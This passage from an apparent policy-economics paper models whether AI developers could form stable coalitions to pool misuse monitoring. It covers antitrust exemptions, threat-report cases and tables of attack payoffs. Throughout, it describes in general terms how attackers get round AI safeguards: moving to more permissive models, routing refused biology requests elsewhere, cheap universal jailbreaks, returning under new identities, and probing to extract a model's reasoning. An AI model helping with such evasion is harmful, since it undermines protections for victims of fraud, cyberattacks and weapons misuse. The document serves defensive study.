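In the same month, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill while Congress was still negotiating it. The administration was hostile to a broad exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* covers the companies' request for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. "Moat-digging" is business slang for building barriers against competitors.

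In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. Their opposition does not necessarily extend to joint monitoring. Guidance might be enough for that, since joint monitoring is probably legal already and the main obstacle is uncertainty about the law. But guidance would not stop private lawsuits, whereas an exemption would give companies a defence in court.

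Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that state governments can also allow AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. Courts have long accepted that federal antitrust law does not forbid conduct that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises. A state would need officials able to supervise the companies' work, and they might find it difficult to supervise an exchange of sensitive warnings without exposing the information to more people.

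The July bill covers both kinds of cooperation, so opponents of a slowdown have a reason to resist all of it. Supporters of pooled misuse defences might do better with a separate bill limited to information and assistance.

### Who is outside

All six members of the Forum are American companies or belong to one. SpaceXAI is not a member, though it is a defendant in the September suit alongside three companies that are. In February 2026 the Forum said it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this.

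The planned standards body may start with an even smaller group. 李's Chinese news report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says that the body's first round of evaluations will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models. They could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. The founders had not yet settled the membership rules, and some people in the industry feared the body would make it harder for competitors, especially open-source developers, to help set standards.

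No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, and including one would be difficult. American companies have accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models, and a warning that explains how they detect distillation would also help a copier avoid detection. Export controls may also restrict what American companies can share, which is one reason Meserole asked for guidance on them. The July bill would not help much, since it treats AI development by certain foreign states as a threat.

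Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can share jailbreaks and test results like other developers, and can build in safeguards before release. But wherever they are based, they cannot see what people ask copies running on their own computers, or ban them from using those copies, so they have no monitoring of those copies to contribute to a pool.

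## How far the theorems apply to AI developers in 2026

The theorems on stable coalitions assume that a single attacker sees the coverage of every route, picks one route and has no options outside them. They also assume that the defenders know almost exactly what the attacker wants. Open-weight models that nobody monitors already give attackers an outside option. Threat reports and recent research give some idea of how well the other assumptions hold.

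### What attackers gain

Developers have learned a lot about what attackers want. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes suspected Russian spies who copied the mailboxes of drone companies, criminals who threatened to leak stolen data, and a hacktivist who built a search engine for the personal data of political opponents. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that attackers had moved within the preceding year from using AI for productivity to deploying AI-enabled malware in live operations. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 percent of the 832 accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026 used AI to write malware.

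There is much less evidence of how much a successful attack is worth to the attacker. One group in the September report stole about 26 gigabytes from a victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, but that was an asking price. OpenAI found romance scammers who calculated a "kill" value for each victim, the amount they hoped to take in the final payment. Their messages suggested that they made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Even a known sum can be converted wrongly, as in OpenAI's caption to one demand, which puts 20.5 million rupiah at $12,000 when it was worth about $1,200.

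Espionage and propaganda have no asking price. Anthropic grades influence operations by how far their content spreads, but spread is a poor guide to what a client will pay. One French advertising agency apparently had paying customers even though its network of about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles, drew little visible interest from real readers.

These figures also describe whole operations in which AI did only some of the work, but applying the theory requires the difference between success and failure on a single misuse route. And Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they are not a fair sample even of the attackers it caught.

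Attackers' choices may be more informative than their revenues. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's model. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff switched specifically because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. So attackers do respond to coverage, as the theorems require. But a switch like this shows only that the attacker preferred one option to another, not by how much.

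Suppose A and B conclude from such evidence that influence operations are worth somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 to the attacker, and that the other two routes are worth 1. If the true value is v, level coverage of influence operations with two pooled teams is 2v/(2v + 1):

| Value of influence operations to the attacker | Coverage of influence operations | Coverage of each other route |
|---|---|---|
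| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1.5 | 0.750 | 0.625 |

This is far beyond the small errors that Mutzari and colleagues had in mind. If every value in the range is equally likely, A and B can keep the probability of an attack on influence operations below 0.1 only by making that route about 0.1 less attractive than the others on average. With δ and ε both at 0.1, the formula for the running example gives a slack of 3.5. No developer can lose more than 3, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

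A wide margin still works here. If A and B plan for a value of 1.5, the attacker will choose cyber operations whatever the true value is, and each developer expects to lose 0.75 instead of 0.67. The margin increases expected losses more when they are equally unsure about all three routes. To be certain that the attacker chooses cyber operations, they would have to cover that route at only 0.4 and the others at 0.8, and each would expect to lose 1.2. Separate teams with the same margin would each lose 1.25, so the gain from pooling shrinks from about 0.10 to 0.05, which is the main way poor knowledge of payoffs weakens the case for a coalition.

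### When A and B disagree

Two developers can also reach different estimates, because each sees only part of what attackers do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described criminals who planned to use a previously unknown software flaw to break into many systems at once. Google's analysts inferred from the style of the code that an AI model had helped, but did not believe the model was Gemini. If the analysts were right, the best evidence of what the criminals wanted was in another developer's records.

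Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps that split its work among several companies' models. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, another company's model suggested replies for paid human workers, and a third model produced profile pictures. No single provider could have seen the whole fraud from its own records. Anthropic passed the details to the other providers.

The robustness theorem holds under small disagreements. Suppose instead that A thinks influence operations are worth 0.5 to the attacker and B thinks they are worth 1.5. They could base the pool's coverage on either estimate or on the midpoint. The table shows the loss each developer expects under its own estimate.

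| Estimate the pool uses | Coverage of influence operations | A's expected loss in the pool | B's expected loss in the pool | B's expected loss if it leaves and A keeps to its old share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's (0.5) | 0.500 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Midpoint (1.0) | 0.667 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| B's (1.5) | 0.750 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

If the pool uses A's estimate, B expects the attacker to choose influence operations and succeed half the time. B will leave even if A retaliates, because it believes it can hold its loss to about 1.2 whatever A does. If the pool uses the midpoint instead, B stays only if A threatens to retaliate by guarding against fraud full-time.

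The pool is stable if it uses B's estimate. A thinks this wastes coverage on influence operations and raises its own loss from 0.50 to 0.75, but it would expect to lose 0.86 if it left and B kept to its share. In this example, the two can disagree widely and still stay together, as long as they plan for the higher estimate.

Members would also have a reason to lie if the pool relied on their estimates. Suppose every route is really worth 1 to the attacker, but B persuades A that fraud is worth only 0.5. The pool then covers fraud at 0.5 and the other routes at 0.75, so the attacker chooses fraud. B's expected loss falls from 0.67 to 0.50, while A's rises to 1.50. Members would be safer exchanging the evidence behind their estimates, and the Forum's agreement already lets them share some of it. Disagreement weakens the case for a stable coalition, but it is one of the easier problems to reduce.

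### Attackers who go elsewhere

An attacker can use a model from a developer outside the coalition. Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported regions covert access to American models. The platform's developers programmed it to use more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse, and wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude.

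Finding a more permissive model may be easy. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets out a minimum standard for safeguards from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model and type of misuse. Safeguards varied greatly between companies and between types of misuse, and some could be broken quickly and cheaply. According to the report, attackers stopped by one model could try others.

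Suppose the attacker in the running example can use an outside model that nobody monitors, and that this is worth 0.4 to it. A and B then need coverage of only slightly more than 0.6 on each route to make it leave. The benefit of pooling depends on how good the outside model is:

| Value of the outside model to the attacker | Coverage needed to drive it away | Each developer's expected loss with separate teams | Each developer's expected loss with pooled teams |
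|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Separate teams can reach coverage of at most 0.618, and pooled teams 0.667. Pooling is therefore very valuable to A and B if the outside model is worth between 0.333 and 0.382 to the attacker, because only a pool can then drive the attacker away. If the outside model is worth more than 0.382, A and B can drive the attacker away without pooling. As unmonitored models improve, developers that care only about misuse of their own models will have less reason to pool, although the pool would remain stable.

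An attacker with an outside option worth 0.4 will always get at least 0.4, and the victims bear the harm whichever model the attacker uses. Raising coverage from 0.5 to 0.6 helps the victims because the attacker's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.667 does not help them, because the attacker moves to the outside model and still gets 0.4. If A cared as much about cyberattacks through the outside model as about those through its own, it would expect to lose 0.8, and extra monitoring by members would not reduce that loss. Members could do more by helping outside developers improve their safeguards, or by fixing the software flaws that attackers exploit.

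Driving attackers to a weaker model can be worthwhile, though. Anthropic found a researcher planning work to make bird flu viruses better adapted to mammals. Safeguards on the company's stronger models blocked this kind of request, so all the exchanges took place on its weakest class of models. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help.

Attackers also move between developers that could join the same pool, as Zhipu did, which strengthens the case for pooling. Suppose developer A covers fraud through its model at 0.75 and developer B at 0.5. The attacker uses B's model and succeeds half the time. If the two developers spread the same total effort evenly, both models have coverage of 0.625 and the attacker succeeds 37.5 percent of the time.

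The attacker can also do nothing. If an attack costs it 0.35 in time and money, pooled teams deter it and separate teams do not. But attacks are becoming cheaper. Anthropic concludes that autonomous AI reduces the skill and labour each campaign needs while leaving the possible gains largely unchanged, so targets once barely worth attacking become viable. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous systems of several AI agents. They use these systems to speed up multi-stage intrusions, according to Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026). If the cost of an attack fell to 0.1, A and B would need coverage of 0.9 on every route to deter it, which would take 2.7 teams rather than the two they have.

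### Tools that watch several routes

Human investigators can follow only a limited number of cases, but software can screen for fraud and influence operations at the same time. If A's software did this reliably and B's team stayed on cyber operations, all three routes would be fully covered and pooling would add little.

Because real filters miss some attacks, developers might gain more by combining software than by combining teams. If A's filter and B's filter each catch two thirds of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch eight ninths, but the second filter adds nothing if both miss the same attacks. In the original example, covering eight ninths of attacks would take 2.67 teams.

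The theory is less encouraging about tools that guard fixed bundles of targets, because two defenders may need to leave part of a bundle unguarded to reach an equilibrium. In the square example from Song and colleagues, each defender can fully cover two targets, so together they have enough protection for all four. But in the equilibrium the paper gives, one target has full coverage, two have half, and the one under attack has none, so half the available protection goes unused.

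This waste does not hurt the defenders in that model, because coverage only diverts attacks. AI developers would lose by leaving a route open, so they might not behave this way. Song and colleagues also need further conditions on the bundles to extend their method beyond two defenders, and they do not study coalitions. Whether developers with such tools could form a stable coalition is an open question.

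Filters also block legitimate users, a harm that the security games leave out. Suppose 100 of a million requests are malicious, and a filter catches two thirds of those but blocks 1 percent of the rest. It stops about 67 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

Better filters might not solve this, because a legitimate user and an attacker can make the same request. Anthropic let two projects on toxins proceed largely unimpeded because the work could lead to new medicines as well as poisons. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) models the problem as a one-shot, zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender. An AI gives advice without knowing which of them will receive it, and the results concern the trade-off between helping the defender and not helping the attacker. When a developer can't tell the two apart, it has to choose between more coverage and more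 customers, which gives it a reason to provide less coverage than a coalition would want.

### Findings that can be copied

A warning about a new jailbreak is as useful to the sixth developer that receives it as to the first, whereas a team guarding one route can't guard another at the same time. This difference changes both the benefits of a coalition and the ways it can fail.

Suppose each of six developers can produce one finding about attackers at a cost of 0.3. Each finding reduces the expected misuse losses of every developer that has it by 0.2. No developer would produce a finding only for itself, because the cost of 0.3 exceeds its own benefit of 0.2. If all six produce a finding and share it, each gains 6 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The table assumes that developers that leave the coalition no longer receive the others' findings.

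| What a developer does | Its net gain |
|---|---|
| Contributes, along with the other five | 0.9 |
| Stays and receives five findings but contributes none | 1.0 |
| Leaves with two others, and the three share among themselves | 0.3 |
| Leaves alone | 0 |

Copying considerably strengthens the case for a stable coalition. No group gains by leaving, because a smaller group has fewer findings to share. This is true whether or not the remaining members stay together, so the coalition is stable without retaliation, even under the assumption that made the gamma-core empty in the four-developer game.

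The danger is that a member stays but contributes nothing, which gets it 1.0 instead of 0.9. If all six do this, nobody produces findings and everyone gets 0. The core does not capture this, and a voluntary arrangement such as the Forum's cannot force members to contribute.

Economists studied the same problem when the US government encouraged companies to share information about computer security. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) found that firms that share spend less on their own security, although they may still end up better protected. Without suitable incentives, each firm withholds its own information and tries to benefit from the others' spending. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more optimistic conclusion. In its model, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other,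 and sharing is worth more in industries where products are close substitutes, as those of the leading AI developers arguably are.

Both results are theoretical, and AI developers publish too little about their contributions for anyone to tell which result fits them better. Sharing only with contributors would remove the reward for staying silent. But the pool would have to judge the quality of contributions, since a member could meet a simple quota with trivial findings.

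Developers also give much of this information away. Anthropic's September report lists internet addresses, domains and app names that attackers used, and the company says it hopes the report will help other developers recognise similar patterns. Anyone can use what it publishes without giving anything back. This is good for the public, but it means a developer loses less by leaving a pool.

Companies face a similar temptation to loosen their own safeguards. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which uses game theory to test AI models, includes a scenario in which two AI companies negotiate an informal standard for preventing abuse. If both enforce strict safeguards, they lose some risky customers but misuse falls sharply. If only one quietly loosens its safeguards, it wins those customers and still benefits from the other's strictness, which is the best outcome for it and the worst for the other. Each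 company therefore does better by loosening, whatever the other does. The scenario is invented, so it is not evidence of how often real companies face these payoffs, but it illustrates why a pool would have to monitor its members' safeguards as well as their contributions of staff and information.

Timing may also be a source of conflict. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models how long a company should let defenders use a new AI model before releasing it more widely. The company weighs its own cost of delay against the benefit to defenders, so it may choose a shorter period than would be best for society. The paper leaves competition between companies for later work. Competition would probably shorten the period further, since a company that waits could lose customers to one that does not.

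### Attackers who specialise, return and probe

Real developers face many attackers, most of whom seem unlikely to switch freely between routes. The romance scammers that OpenAI banned had departments for finding victims, receiving them and supervising staff. Such an organisation would not turn to espionage just because fraud monitoring improved.

Suppose a third of attackers are committed to each route in the running example. Without any agreement, A will guard fraud full-time and B will guard influence operations full-time, because those are the routes they fear most. Only attacks on cyber operations succeed, and each developer expects to lose 2/3, the same as in the pool. Neither gains from steering attacks, and their teams never overlap. The same is true of an attacker that tries all three routes at once, except that the losses are three times as large.

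Specialised attackers thus make cooperation easier and less necessary. Where developers fear the same routes, a pool would still help by keeping their teams from duplicating work. A large and varied set of attackers also responds more smoothly to changes in coverage than a single attacker, so small errors in coverage matter less. But the 2022 theorems cover an attacker who nearly always picks the best route, and a varied set of attackers does not behave that way.

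Attackers also come back. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the biology platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days and was soon using new identities. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a covert influence operation, probably from Russia, had returned. Google found attackers using automated registration to replace their accounts.

In the model, a failed attack ends the game. Suppose instead that after each failure, the attacker tries the same route again with fixed probability β. If coverage is c, it eventually succeeds with probability (1 − c)/(1 − β·c).

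| Chance of returning after each failure | Chance of eventual success against pooled teams | Chance of eventual success against separate teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.382 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.553 |
| 0.9 | 0.833 | 0.861 |

Pooling makes little difference against an attacker who almost always returns. Reducing the chance of return from 0.9 to 0.5 helps far more, even if the teams stay separate. Developers might achieve part of that reduction by telling one another whom they have banned and how to recognise those attackers under new names. This favours a coalition that shares information over one that merges monitoring teams. Sharing does not always keep attackers out, however. Anthropic had told the affected AI companies about the biology platform, and its operator still returned.

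Finally, attackers see coverage only roughly. The pool built for an attacker with δ = 0.001 steered attacks by covering cyber operations at 0.659 and the other routes at 0.671. Some attackers may be patient enough to detect that difference, since Anthropic caught one lab that had made more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would extract Claude's reasoning. But most attackers would never notice a gap of 0.012. Detecting it reliably would take about 12,000 attempts on each of two routes, whereas a gap of 0.1 would take fewer than 200 per route.

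The reassuring result from Korzhyk and colleagues about attackers who observe nothing covers a single defender, not a coalition. In the running example, an attacker who cannot detect the gap might choose among the three routes at random. A and B would each still expect to lose 0.67, because their fears are symmetric. Developers with less balanced fears could not count on that, and would need a wider gap to steer attacks at all.

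Defenders might even benefit from the attacker's limited information. *Concealment of Intent* (2025) and *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) model attackers who look for a defender's weak points, and find that the defender can do better by misleading them about where those points are. A coalition would have to keep such a deception secret, and any member that left would still know the secret. Neither paper models more than one defender, so it remains unclear whether sharing the secret would help hold a coalition together or make a departure more damaging.
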